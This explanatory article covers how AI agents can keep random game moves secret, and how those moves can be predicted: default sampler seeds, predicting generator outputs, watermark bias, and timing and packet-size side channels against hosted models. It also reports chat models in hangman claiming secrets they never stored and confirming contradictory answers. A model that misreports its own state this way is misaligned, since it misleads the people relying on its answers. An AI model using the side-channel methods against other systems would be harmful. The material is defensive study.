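The same reasoning applies to other zero-sum games. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (Valizadeh and Gohari, 2017) builds on a 2002 result by Olivier Gossner and Nicolas Vieille. Let *J*(*h*) be the most the agent can guarantee in one round with a mix of entropy at most *h*. In a long match with *h* random bits per round, the agent's best guaranteed average approaches the lowest concave curve that never falls below *J*. In the worked example, this curve is a straight line from −1 with no random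 bits to 0.2 with 0.97 bits per round. The agent breaks even at about 0.81 bits per round, which is enough to randomize in five rounds out of six.

Random bits protect the agent only to the extent that they are secret. Valizadeh and Gohari show that when the opponent sees a partial copy of the agent's random source, *h* becomes the entropy left in the source given that copy. For example, if the opponent can guess each of the agent's fair bits correctly 90 percent of the time, each bit has only 0.47 bits of entropy left. An agent that plays matching pennies with these bits directly loses 0.8 per round. In a long match, it can reduce the loss to about 0.53 per round by condensing blocks of these bits into fewer bits that are almost completely secret.

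### Repeated games that need little randomness

Hubáček and colleagues asked which other repeated games need this many random bits. They prove that if every equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game requires a player to use at least *β* bits, then every equilibrium of the *n*-round version requires at least *nβ* bits. Future rounds don't lower the requirement, because a player can take any profitable deviation and then return to maximin play, which still guarantees the value of the game.

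When the players' interests are only partly opposed, threats of punishment can replace most of the secret random bits. One example adds two actions, "cooperate" and "punish", to matching pennies. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. A player who plays heads or tails against a cooperator gets 6, and the cooperator gets −3. A player facing a punisher gets at most −3. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose between heads and tails by tossing a coin, which gives each an average payoff of 0.

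Over 1,000 rounds, both players can instead cooperate 999 times and toss a coin only in the last round, so each needs one random bit instead of 1,000. A player who cheats gains 3 once but then loses at least 3, because the other player punishes them for the rest of the match. However, punishing also hurts the punisher, who may not carry out the threat.

*Playing repeated games with sublinear randomness* (Arthaud, 2023) shows that either a repeated game has equilibria that need only a fixed amount of randomness, however many rounds are played, or in every equilibrium at least one player's use of randomness grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Zero-sum games that require mixing are all of the second kind.

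### Stretching a short seed

The opponent's procedure is practical against a 32-bit seed, but against 900 bits it would have to list about 10²⁷¹ strings. An agent may therefore be safe with far fewer than *n* random bits if its opponent has limited computing power and no shortcut exists.

Cryptographers formalize the absence of shortcuts with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. "Hard to reverse" means that if someone picks an input at random and reveals only the output, no efficient program has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives that output. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

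A cryptographic generator is an efficient algorithm that stretches a random seed into a longer string that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness with more than a negligible advantage. Johan Håstad and three colleagues proved in 1999 that such generators exist if and only if one-way functions do.

Budinich and Fortnow show that an agent can then play *n* rounds of matching pennies with a much shorter seed and lose only a negligible amount per round to any efficient opponent. If some efficient opponent did better, it would win at least one round noticeably more than half the time. Anyone could then test an unknown string by playing the opponent's program against it and checking that round. The program would win more often against the generator's output than against truly random bits, which it would beat exactly half the time. The test would therefore distinguish the two,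 which contradicts the definition.

The theorem concerns very long matches and doesn't specify a seed length. Cryptographers commonly use 128 or 256 bits. Listing all 128-bit seeds at a trillion per second would take about 10¹⁹ years. A short seed is unsafe even with a cryptographic generator, because an opponent can still list every 32-bit seed.

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Hubáček and colleagues show that if they don't, efficient opponents can profit from an agent whose supply of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds in every two-player zero-sum game where neither player has a pure strategy that is always at least as good as the alternatives. The profit they prove possible may be small, and they leave open whether an efficient opponent can always win a constant amount per round.

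A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow argued that nobody had a viable approach to this question and predicted that neither people nor machines would settle it in his lifetime. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart that researchers had long considered a warm-up. The result makes Fortnow's forecast look less secure, but it supports cryptographers' assumption that P ≠ NP. Even a proof of P ≠ NP wouldn't show that one-way functions exist, because a one-way function must be hard to reverse on typical inputs, not just on the worst ones.

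In a short match, an owner who distrusts the assumption can avoid it by using truly random bits. A thousand of them fit in 125 bytes, and they protect the agent against opponents with unlimited computing power.

### Why an ordinary generator is not enough

Most software uses random number generators designed for simulations, where the numbers only need the right statistical properties. Developers check these generators with a fixed set of tests. A cryptographic generator must pass every efficient test, including one that an opponent designs after reading its code. A player of matching pennies needs bits that no efficient program can predict from the earlier ones noticeably better than chance. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that these two requirements are equivalent.

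A linear congruential generator is a simple example of the ordinary kind. It multiplies its current number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a third. With the rule "multiply by 5, add 3 and take the remainder after dividing by 16", the sequence from 7 runs 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12 and so on. It visits all 16 possible numbers before repeating, so odd and even numbers are equally common, but they alternate. An agent that showed heads on odd numbers and tails on even ones would pass a test of whether heads and tails were equally common, yet lose every round to an opponent who noticed the pattern.

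Better generators hide such patterns but are still not secure. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (Tao and Barkeshli, 2025) studied permuted congruential generators, which scramble each number before releasing it. NumPy, the Python numerical library, uses one by default. These generators pass the demanding BigCrush statistical tests, but Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues showed in 2020 how to recover the internal state of the full-size version from 64 outputs. The attack takes up to 20,000 processor-hours, or 20 hours on 1,000 processors.

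That attack uses complete outputs of 64 bits each. A move in matching pennies may reveal only one bit, but hiding the rest doesn't guarantee safety. Tao and Barkeshli trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind language models, to continue number sequences from small generators. When a linear congruential generator released only the top bit of its 16-bit state, the network predicted the 256th output with 95 percent accuracy. An opponent with that accuracy would win an average of 0.9 per round. The network had been trained on examples and wasn't given the constants behind the sequence it was predicting.

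These experiments don't directly threaten full-size generators. The largest permuted generator had a 22-bit state, and the number of outputs the network needed grew with the square root of the number of states. If that trend continued to NumPy's 128-bit state, the network would need about 10¹⁹ outputs. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, reached 32-bit states with plain linear congruential generators. But an agent's opponent may know the exact generator and can design an attack for it. A cryptographic generator is safer because cryptographers design and test it against such opponents.

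### One secret for the whole match

If the agent generates its random bits from a seed, the owner must keep the seed secret until the last move of the match, because a leaked seed reveals every later move. If the agent draws fresh random bits for each round instead, a leak of one round's bits reveals only that round's move.

The owner can limit the damage from a stolen seed by replacing the seed with fresh random bits from time to time. If the agent gets a new, independent seed every 100 rounds of matching pennies, an opponent who steals one can win at most 100 coins with it. Between replacements, the agent's policy, code and past moves can be public, but its defense depends on keeping the seed secret, which may be only 16 or 32 bytes long.

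## Who controls the sampling seed: open weights and hosted models

If an agent uses a language model's token sampler to make its random draws, its owner has to keep the sampler's seed secret. An owner who runs an open-weights model can choose the seed, but one who uses a provider's hosted model often can't and may never learn who else knows it.

### From seed to token

Suppose an agent plays a version of rock-paper-scissors in which paper earns 2 for beating rock, so the equilibrium probabilities are 1/4 rock, 1/4 paper and 1/2 scissors. The model's scores are 0 for rock, 0 for paper and 0.69 for scissors, which give these probabilities at temperature 1.

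Inverse-transform sampling, described earlier, lays the probabilities end to end. Rock covers 0 to 0.25, paper covers 0.25 to 0.5, and scissors covers 0.5 to 1. If the seed makes the generator produce 0.37, the agent plays paper.

The Gumbel-max method uses a separate random number *uᵢ* for every token. It turns each number into noise, adds the noise to the token's score *zᵢ*, and picks the token with the highest total:

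$$
z_i + \tau g_i, \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i).
$$

| Token | Score | Random number | Noise | Total at temperature 1 | Total at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0.29 | −0.21 | −0.21 | −0.11 |
| Paper | 0 | 0.76 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.65 |
| Scissors | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 0.92 |

Paper wins at temperature 1. With the same random numbers, scissors wins at temperature 0.5, because the noise counts for less.

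For each token, −ln *uᵢ* behaves like a random waiting time. The token with the highest total is the one whose waiting time, divided by its weight *e*^(*zᵢ*/*τ*), is shortest. The probability of this happening for a given token equals its share of the total weight, so the method matches the temperature formula given earlier. The weights here are 1, 1 and 2, so the method picks scissors half the time.

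*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that most modern serving software, such as the open-source program vLLM, uses Gumbel-max because it runs faster on graphics processors (GPUs). Some Hugging Face software uses the inverse transform. Both methods are deterministic once the seed is fixed, but they can turn the same seed into different tokens. An opponent who wants to replay a choice therefore needs the sampling code as well as the weights, the prompt, the settings and the seed. vLLM's sampling code is public, and its core is only a few dozen lines long.

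Without the seed, an opponent can only estimate the odds from repeated runs. If the true probability is *p*, the standard error after *n* runs is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .
$$

For paper, with *p* = 1/4, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points after 100 runs and 0.43 after 10,000. A hundred runs are enough to identify a model that plays one action 95 percent of the time, but no number of runs gives an opponent an advantage over a model that plays the equilibrium odds.

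The opponent may also try to work out the seed from the agent's earlier output. With open weights, it needs to compute the model's scores for that output only once, and can then test each candidate seed by regenerating the noise. Searching all 32-bit seeds, as in the earlier calculation, therefore remains practical.

### Open weights and default seeds

An owner who runs an open model can give the sampler a secret seed, but the software may not do this by default. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the current engine uses seed 0 unless the operator chooses another, so results stay consistent from one run of the program to the next, even at a positive temperature. Operators can't leave the seed unset, because vLLM may use several workers that have to sample the same tokens.

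An earlier version of vLLM's *Reproducibility* also describes the previous engine, which had no default seed and gave different results on every run at a positive temperature. An owner who upgraded without changing any settings would have moved from an unpredictable seed to a public one.

A seed of 0 fixes where a sequence of random numbers starts. Each request uses some of those numbers, so to predict a later draw, an opponent also has to know what the server has processed since it started. If an agent starts a new process for every match, the sequence restarts and there are no earlier requests to account for. If its first prompt is also always the same, its first move is likely to be the same too, and an opponent who has played it once can predict that move without a copy of the model.

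The default seed can cause losses even when nobody is trying to predict an agent's moves. Suppose two owners run the same model on identical machines with seed 0, and their agents play matching pennies. The model gives heads and tails equal scores. As long as the two servers stay in step, their samplers add the same noise to the same tokens, so both agents always show the same side. The player who wins by matching therefore wins every round, even though each agent's moves, viewed alone, look like fair coin tosses.

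vLLM also accepts a separate seed with each request, so an owner can supply a new secret number every time, as long as the software allows.

llama.cpp, another program for running open models, uses a time-based seed by default, so its output changes on every run, according to Aspose's *Seed*, a vendor's settings guide. But a seed that changes on every run can still be guessed. If it counted seconds and an opponent knew the hour in which the program started, the opponent would have only 3,600 candidates to test. Defaults can also change between versions, as vLLM's did. Owners who use Ollama or Hugging Face's Transformers library should likewise set a secret seed instead of relying on the default.

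Even with the right seed, an opponent may not reproduce vLLM's output exactly. Its developers promise reproducible results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM, and the way vLLM schedules requests can also affect the output. When an operator processes a fixed set of prompts offline, turning off multiprocessing makes the scheduling deterministic. Live servers can be reproducible in vLLM's batch-invariant mode, in which the output doesn't depend on scheduling. Before vLLM had this mode, its developers offered no reproducibility for live servers.

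### Why rounding errors are not a dependable secret

The remaining variation, which an owner might hope to use as private randomness, comes from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of the variation to server load. A server handles several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch. If the server received exactly the same requests again, it would produce exactly the same output, but a single customer sees variation because other customers' requests change. A common explanation had been that parallel processors finish their work in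 an unpredictable order, but He found that this doesn't affect the computations a language model uses to produce text.

He asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model gave 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long. They all began with the same 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 of the 1,000 responses went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City".

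This is far too little randomness for a game. If the agent had used that choice to pick heads or tails in matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on Queens would have won an average of 0.984 per round. An agent that had to name its move within the first 102 tokens would have had no randomness. Even the complete answers in this sample contain at most log₂ 80, or about 6.3, bits of entropy.

Small differences have more chances to grow into different answers when a model reasons at length. But nothing makes those answers appear with the right frequencies, and an opponent who uses the same server can influence its load by sending requests. The operator can also remove the variation. When He switched to batch-invariant computations, all 1,000 answers were identical. These computations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

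Rounding gives even less protection against an opponent who has the seed, because a small change in the scores matters only when two totals are nearly tied. Karvonen and colleagues generated text with three open models, then used a trusted copy to work out the expected token at each position. The table shows how often the expected token matched the one generated.

| Model | Right seed, same type of GPU | Right seed, different GPU | Wrong seed |
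|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 97% | 85% |

The figures for a wrong seed are high because the next word in ordinary prose is often nearly certain. These tests gave the copy the correct text up to each token, whereas an opponent predicting a move has to get the whole sequence right. If matches were independent from one token to the next, an opponent would reproduce 20 of Llama's tokens in a row more than 80 percent of the time with the right seed and about 0.4 percent with a wrong one.

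### Hosted models: the provider draws

Customers of a hosted model send a prompt and receive text, and the provider's software makes the random draws in between. Some providers let customers set the seed but don't guarantee that it will reproduce the same output. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a random seed by default and a "best effort" to repeat the answer if the customer sets one. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers the same best effort, but OpenAI has deprecated the seed setting. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" if the customer repeats the seed and every other setting, and OpenAI supplies a fingerprint that shows when its system has changed. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint match.

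Customers are losing some of this control. A user who posted *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* on OpenAI's forum could not find a seed setting in the Responses interface, which OpenAI recommends for new projects. Tessl reproduces a list of settings for Anthropic's Python library from late 2025, and that list has no seed either. Anthropic has warned that results aren't fully deterministic even at temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), requests that set the temperature can fail on Claude Haiku 5.5. The reseller OpenRouter lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on Claude Opus 4.7.

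The lack of a seed setting mostly helps an agent that needs private draws, because other customers can't choose a seed and replay the agent's answer. But the agent's owner has to trust the provider, since the owner can't inspect how the provider makes the draw or prove afterward that it was fair.

Fixing the seed is usually a mistake when an opponent knows the agent's policy. Developers do it to make their software easier to test, and they often copy the seed from an example. Google Cloud's sample code uses seed 5 with a temperature of zero, and Microsoft's example uses seed 42. An opponent would try numbers like these first, and because the provider tries to repeat its answer when the seed is the same, a correct guess would help the opponent predict what the agent will do.

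If both sides use the same hosted model from the same provider, the opponent can send it the agent's prompt many times and estimate how likely each answer is, just as it could with a downloaded copy. But if the provider uses a new random seed for each request, the opponent's samples don't reveal which answer the agent will draw.

The provider is in a much stronger position because it has the weights, the agent's prompt and the seed, and it sees the agent's answer before the opponent does. An employee or intruder with the same access could pass the move to the opponent in time for the opponent to use it. The agent therefore cannot keep its random draw private from its own provider, or from anyone the provider chooses to help.

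An owner can avoid this by running the random number tool on its own machine and playing the drawn action without reporting it to the hosted model.

### Checkers who want the seed

Customers who need to know what they are paying for have a reason to want less secrecy, because a host can run a compressed version of a model to save money, or run the right model incorrectly. Karvonen and colleagues cite a comparison in which some hosts of the open model Kimi K2 made tool calls that were only 61 to 72 percent similar to those of a reference version. They also mention a bug at Anthropic that stopped the most likely tokens from being sampled and went undetected for weeks. Cryptographic proofs can show that a model was run correctly, but one system takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

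Their own method, Token-DiFR, is much cheaper. The provider generates text with a seed that it shares with a checker. The checker then runs the finished text through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, adds the same Gumbel noise to the scores, and finds the token *t̂* that should have won at each position. If the provider reported token *t*, its shortfall is

$$
\delta = (z_{\hat t} + \tau g_{\hat t}) - (z_t + \tau g_t).
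$$

The shortfall is zero when the tokens match. In the example at temperature 1, paper should win, so a provider that reported scissors would have a shortfall of 0.15, and one that reported rock would have 1.50. Rounding can explain an occasional small shortfall, so the checker averages over many tokens and compares the average with one from trusted hardware.

With 300 tokens, the method separated correctly run models from versions compressed to 4 bits per weight with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A checker without the seed can measure how probable the tokens are on average, but this needs 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect some faults. A dishonest host can also defeat that test by adjusting the temperature, whereas a fixed seed leaves the host almost no room to adjust anything.

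The same precision lets a checker who has the seed, prompt and weights before a move compute the agent's choice, and anyone who steals the seed from the checker can do the same. But Token-DiFR works on finished text, so the provider can withhold the seed until the opponent has committed. Each request then needs its own seed, so that disclosing one doesn't reveal later moves.

A provider that discloses the seed only after the move could still cheat by trying many seeds and disclosing one that produces the move it wants. To prevent this, the provider has to commit to a seed beforehand, for example with a verifiable random function, which produces a number along with proof that it came from a fixed secret key.

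Karvonen and colleagues also propose Activation-DiFR, which lets a customer check for a compressed model without learning the sampling seed. The provider sends a small fingerprint of the model's internal numbers, and the checker compares it with a fingerprint from its own copy of the model. This method detected 4-bit compression from just two tokens. It can't show that the provider sampled honestly, because a dishonest provider could write any text and then compute matching fingerprints for it.

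Both methods require the model's weights. Outsiders can run these checks on open models, but only the provider, or someone it entrusts with the weights, can run them on a closed model.

### Watermarks and the provider's key

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets software recognize text from a particular AI system. United Nations University links the spread of watermarks to Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires AI-generated content to be detectable. It also mentions that Google's SynthID marks text. Anthropic watermarks text from supported Claude models worldwide, including text requested through its API, and extended the watermark to three older models in November 2026.

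Sebastian Raschka, who has explained Claude's watermark, describes how such a watermark works. A secret key and the most recent tokens produce a pseudorandom seed, which gives each candidate for the next token a score. The sampler leans toward candidates with favorable scores. Over many tokens, someone with the key can detect the resulting pattern.

In a game, this lean can matter even in a single token. Suppose a simple watermark adds 1 to the model's score for every favored token, and an agent playing matching pennies gives heads and tails equal scores. If the watermark favors heads but not tails, the probability of heads rises from 50 percent to *e*/(*e* + 1), or about 73 percent. Someone who knows the key can bet on heads and win 0.46 per round on average.

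An opponent without the key may find the same bias. If the agent always writes "My move is" just before its choice, the recent tokens are the same in every round, so the watermark may favor the same side each time, which would show up in the history of play. An opponent who rents the same model could also find the bias by sending it the agent's prompt about 100 times, since a bias of 23 percentage points is roughly five times the standard error for a sample of that size.

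A stricter design would generate all the sampler's noise from the key and the recent tokens. Each choice would still look random to someone who saw it only once, but the same text would always produce the same choice. The provider could compute the agent's move as soon as it had the preceding text. Another customer could learn the move in advance by sending the same prompt, even without the key.

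A commercial watermark's effect on an agent's odds depends on its design, but the agent can avoid the problem by drawing its move outside the model. A watermark of this kind barely changes the probability of a token that is already nearly certain. If the agent's software has drawn paper and the model only has to repeat it, paper's score might exceed that of any other move by 10. Adding 1 to a rival move's score would then raise that move's probability from about 0.005 percent to 0.012 percent.

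## How a random choice leaks before it is played

An agent can draw its move with the right probabilities and a secret seed and still reveal it, because time usually passes between the draw and the opponent's commitment. In that time the agent may write messages, call tools or send data over a network, and any of these can depend on the draw.

### What a partial leak costs

A leak rarely reveals the whole draw. More often, the opponent gets a hint that improves its guess. Suppose the agent plays with equal odds and the opponent guesses each draw correctly with probability *q*. In matching pennies, the opponent wins its correct guesses and loses the rest. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays whatever beats the move it expects, so a correct guess wins the round. If its wrong guesses fall evenly on the other two moves, half of them produce a tie and half a loss. The agent's average loss per round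 is therefore

$$
q-(1-q)=2q-1
\qquad\text{and}\qquad
q-\frac{1-q}{2}=\frac{3q-1}{2}
$$

in the two games respectively.

| Chance of a correct guess | Agent's loss in matching pennies | Agent's loss in rock-paper-scissors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | – | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Uneven errors can make a leak worse than the table shows. If a hint rules out scissors and leaves rock and paper equally likely, the opponent guesses correctly only half the time. But it can play paper, which beats rock and ties with paper, so it gains 0.5 per round instead of the 0.25 it would gain if its errors were evenly split.

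Even small hints reduce the agent's payoff, because any information can lead an opponent who is indifferent between its replies to prefer one. In the earlier worked example, a hint that moves the opponent's estimate of row 1's probability from 0.4 to 0.5 half the time and to 0.3 the other half cuts the agent's average payoff from 0.2 to −0.05 per round.

### When one part of a plan reveals the rest

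Some agents pick a whole plan at random at once, such as which three of ten auctions to enter. A rival who sees the agent register for one auction learns something about the others.

*Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem for guards protecting places such as airports. In its example, a defender has two guards for four targets, and an attacker picks one target knowing how likely each is to be guarded. If the attacker hits target 1 or 2, the defender gets 1 if it is guarded and −2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the defender gets 2 if the target is guarded and −1 if it is not. Without leaks, the defender does best by guarding targets 1 and 2 with probability 2/3 each and targets 3 and 4 with probability 1/3 each, which gives an expected payoff of 0 whichever target is attacked.

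Many schedules produce this coverage, and they differ once the attacker can see whether target 1 has a guard.

| Schedule | Defender's payoff without a leak | Payoff if the attacker sees target 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1 and 2 together (probability 2/3) or 3 and 4 together (1/3) | 0 | −4/3 |
| Use all six pairs: 1 and 2 (10/27), 3 and 4 (1/27), each other pair (4/27) | 0 | −8/9 |
| Always guard 1, and add 2 (5/9), 3 (2/9) or 4 (2/9) | −1/3 | −1/3 |

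Under the first schedule, an attacker who sees a guard at target 1 knows that targets 3 and 4 are empty. The second schedule has the same coverage but weakens this connection. When target 1 leaks, no schedule with that coverage can do better than −8/9. A third of the time target 1 is empty and the attacker attacks it. Otherwise the defender has one guard left for three targets and expects at best −1/3. The third schedule is optimal if target 1 always leaks, but it changes the coverage and does 1/3 worse when nothing leaks. It is better than the second only if the chance of a leak exceeds 3/8.

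Computing the best schedule is hard in general because the defender must consider which targets it guards together as well as how often it guards each one. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step is NP-hard, although the same problem without leaks is easy. The problem with leaks remains manageable if only a few targets can leak.

Their practical remedy keeps each target's coverage probability but changes how the defender draws the schedule. The usual method, comb sampling, stacks the targets' probabilities in columns of height 1, with one column per guard. It then draws a horizontal line at a random height and guards the targets that the line crosses. In the example, this yields only three pairs: 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 4. An attacker who sees a guard at target 1 therefore knows that target 4 is unguarded. Shuffling the targets before every draw produces many more combinations. Another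 method chooses the highest-entropy distribution that gives the required coverage.

In simulated games with 20 targets and 10 guards, a leak reduced the defender's payoff about twice as much under the usual method as under the optimal strategy. When any target could leak, both remedies came close to the optimum. They ran in seconds, while the optimal strategy took about three minutes per game.

### Hidden and visible choices

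In rock-paper-scissors, the agent can publish its random choice as soon as the opponent has moved. Random choices that protect a private fact have to stay secret for longer. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to announce a secret bit or its opposite. The announcement alone reveals nothing about the bit, but anyone who heard it can work out the bit if they learn how the coin landed, even a year later.

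*Information Leakage Games* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2017) analyzes contests of this kind, in which the attacker's payoff is what it learns about a secret. Randomizing makes the defender's action unpredictable, as in any zero-sum game, and also makes the attacker's observations less informative about the secret. The second benefit depends on keeping the random choice hidden even after both sides have moved.

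A follow-up paper, *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018), uses a small example to compare hidden and visible choices. The secret is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The defender runs one of two programs on the secret while the attacker supplies an input, also 0 or 1. The attacker then sees the output. Program 0 multiplies the secret by the input. Program 1 outputs the opposite of the secret if the input is 0. If the input is 1, it outputs the secret with probability 1/3 and the opposite otherwise. The table shows how often the attacker can guess the secret if it knows which program ran.

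| | Attacker's input is 0 | Attacker's input is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender runs program 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Defender runs program 1 | 1 | 2/3 |

If the attacker learns the defender's choice before picking its input, it always discovers the secret. If it learns the choice only after picking its input, the table describes an ordinary zero-sum game. The defender should then run program 0 with probability 2/5, and the attacker guesses correctly 80 percent of the time. If the attacker never learns the choice, the defender should run program 0 with probability 4/7, which limits the attacker to a 5/7 chance of guessing correctly, or about 71 percent. In this case, when the input is 1, the attacker can't tell whether an output of 1 came from program 0 with a secret of 1 or from program 1 with a secret of 0.

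Alvim and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When the attacker can see which program was chosen, the amount they learn is the average over the programs. Hiding the choice never increases that amount and often reduces it. Alvim and colleagues also point out that an attacker may identify the program from its running time, which would make a hidden choice visible.

### Log-probabilities, reasoning and actions

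Some language model interfaces return log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to possible next tokens, given the preceding text. If the model is about to choose rock, paper or scissors with equal odds, each has a log-probability of about −1.10. An opponent who sees these values learns the policy, which it could estimate anyway with a copy of the model, but not which move the model will draw.

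However, written reasoning can settle the choice before the model samples its answer. If the model has already written that paper looks best, paper's log-probability may be −0.01 (a probability of 99 percent), which would reveal the draw.

An opponent with the model's weights can put the agent's visible text into its own copy and compute the odds of each move, even if the interface doesn't provide log-probabilities. For example, if a certain greeting appears more often before rock, so that rock's probability after it is 1/2 and paper and scissors have 1/4 each, the agent loses 0.25 per round on average whenever it writes that greeting. The owner can run the same computation in advance to check that the odds of each move, given everything the opponent could have seen by then, are still the equilibrium odds.

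Agents also leak through what they do. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) describes how an agent's legitimate actions on the web can reveal private context that it never sends to anyone. An agent that has randomly chosen the first of two auctions might look up that auction's rules before bidding, and a rival who runs the website would notice. Filters that search messages for sensitive content have trouble detecting these leaks, because every action is a normal part of the task.

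### Timing and message size

Encryption hides what a message contains but not how long it is. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) gives the size of an encrypted message as the size of the original text plus a constant. If an agent's server sends the word "rock", "paper" or "scissors" in an encrypted message, anyone who can observe the traffic can tell which word it sent, because the words have four, five and eight letters.

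McDonald and Bar Or recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models and trained classifiers to detect conversations about whether money laundering is legal. On a scale where 100 percent is perfect detection, the best classifier scored at least 98 percent for 13 of the models and between 71 and 98 percent for the others. Packet sizes were usually enough without timing. Most services send a reply piece by piece as the model writes it, so the packet sizes reflect the sequence of tokens. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that an earlier attack by Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27 percent of responses and infer the topic of 53 percent.

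Response time can reveal the length of an answer too, because a model writes one token at a time. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) used response times to infer how a model had classified a text, with more than 70 percent precision.

Timing also depends on how predictable the text is. To save time, many services have a small model draft several tokens, which the large model then checks all at once. Predictable text passes the check more often, so it arrives sooner. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, found that one version of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. They could also tell from encrypted traffic alone, with 94.7 percent accuracy, whether someone had asked GPT-3.5 for the first 50 numbers or for 50 random ones. If an opponent could tell heads from tails that accurately from an agent's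 timing, it would win about 0.89 per round.

Combining two weak signals can be much more effective than using either alone. Carlini and Nasr's attack on Claude 3 Opus was only 60 percent accurate when it used timing alone, because the server sometimes put several tokens in one packet. Accuracy rose to 100 percent when they also used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet contained. Such attacks need updating. After about a month, their classifier for GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

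More recent work shows that the problem persists. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) sorted unseen prompts into six categories using only the traffic from a model's replies. They were right 67 percent of the time, against 17 percent for guessing. They also identified which of ten tasks a team of agents was working on, with 66.5 to 78 percent accuracy from a single member's traffic, depending on how the team communicated.

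These experiments recovered topics, tasks and classifications, not random moves in a game. The attackers had to observe traffic between the user and the model, for example from the same Wi-Fi network or an internet provider, and most opponents can't do that. But an opponent who talks to the agent directly can time its replies without special access. How much the timing reveals depends on whether the agent writes different text for different random draws.

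### When there is no secret to leak

A chat model may also say it has made a choice when it has stored none. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard chat interfaces discard a model's private reasoning after each reply, so on the next turn the model sees only the visible conversation. In November 2025, Gemini 3 was asked to host a game of hangman and chose GALAXY in its reasoning. When the player asked whether the word contained an A, the model reasoned as if the word were JUNGLE and said no.

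An agent limited to the visible conversation provably cannot avoid this problem. Suppose the conversation so far fits both GALAXY and JUNGLE. A host whose secret word is GALAXY must answer yes to "Is there an A?", and a host whose word is JUNGLE must answer no. But the conversation is identical in both cases, so the agent is equally likely to answer yes in both, even if it randomizes its answers.

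Baldelli and colleagues tested models by copying each conversation after four turns. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its secret, and in each of the others they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, drawn from five that fitted all the earlier answers. A consistent model would confirm only the secret it revealed. They used hangman and a game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness, with 50 conversations for each of four open models. The table gives the range across the models.

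| What the model could see | Consistent in hangman | Consistent in the illness game |
|---|---|---|
| Visible conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| All its earlier private reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

Four memory systems that search the past conversation didn't help in hangman because that conversation never contained the secret. None exceeded 14 percent. Other researchers test the same ability with twenty questions. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), the model loses as soon as its answers contradict each other. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a special prompt to ask which item the model has in mind.

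Suppose an agent writes "I've chosen, now tell me your move" without having stored a choice. The opponent can't discover the choice early, but the agent will choose after seeing the opponent's move, and nothing ensures that it chooses with the equilibrium probabilities. It might cheat by choosing a winning move, or it might agree to a losing one. GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several different words as its hangman secret, so if an opponent plays paper and asks "You had rock, didn't you?", the agent may well say yes.

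### Closing the leaks

The simplest protection is to draw as late as possible, after the agent has finished its reasoning and sent its messages, so that nothing it wrote earlier can depend on the draw. Waiting has little downside when a move takes effect at once. But an agent that has to transfer money before it bids, or a robot that has to travel, must act on its draw early, and others may notice.

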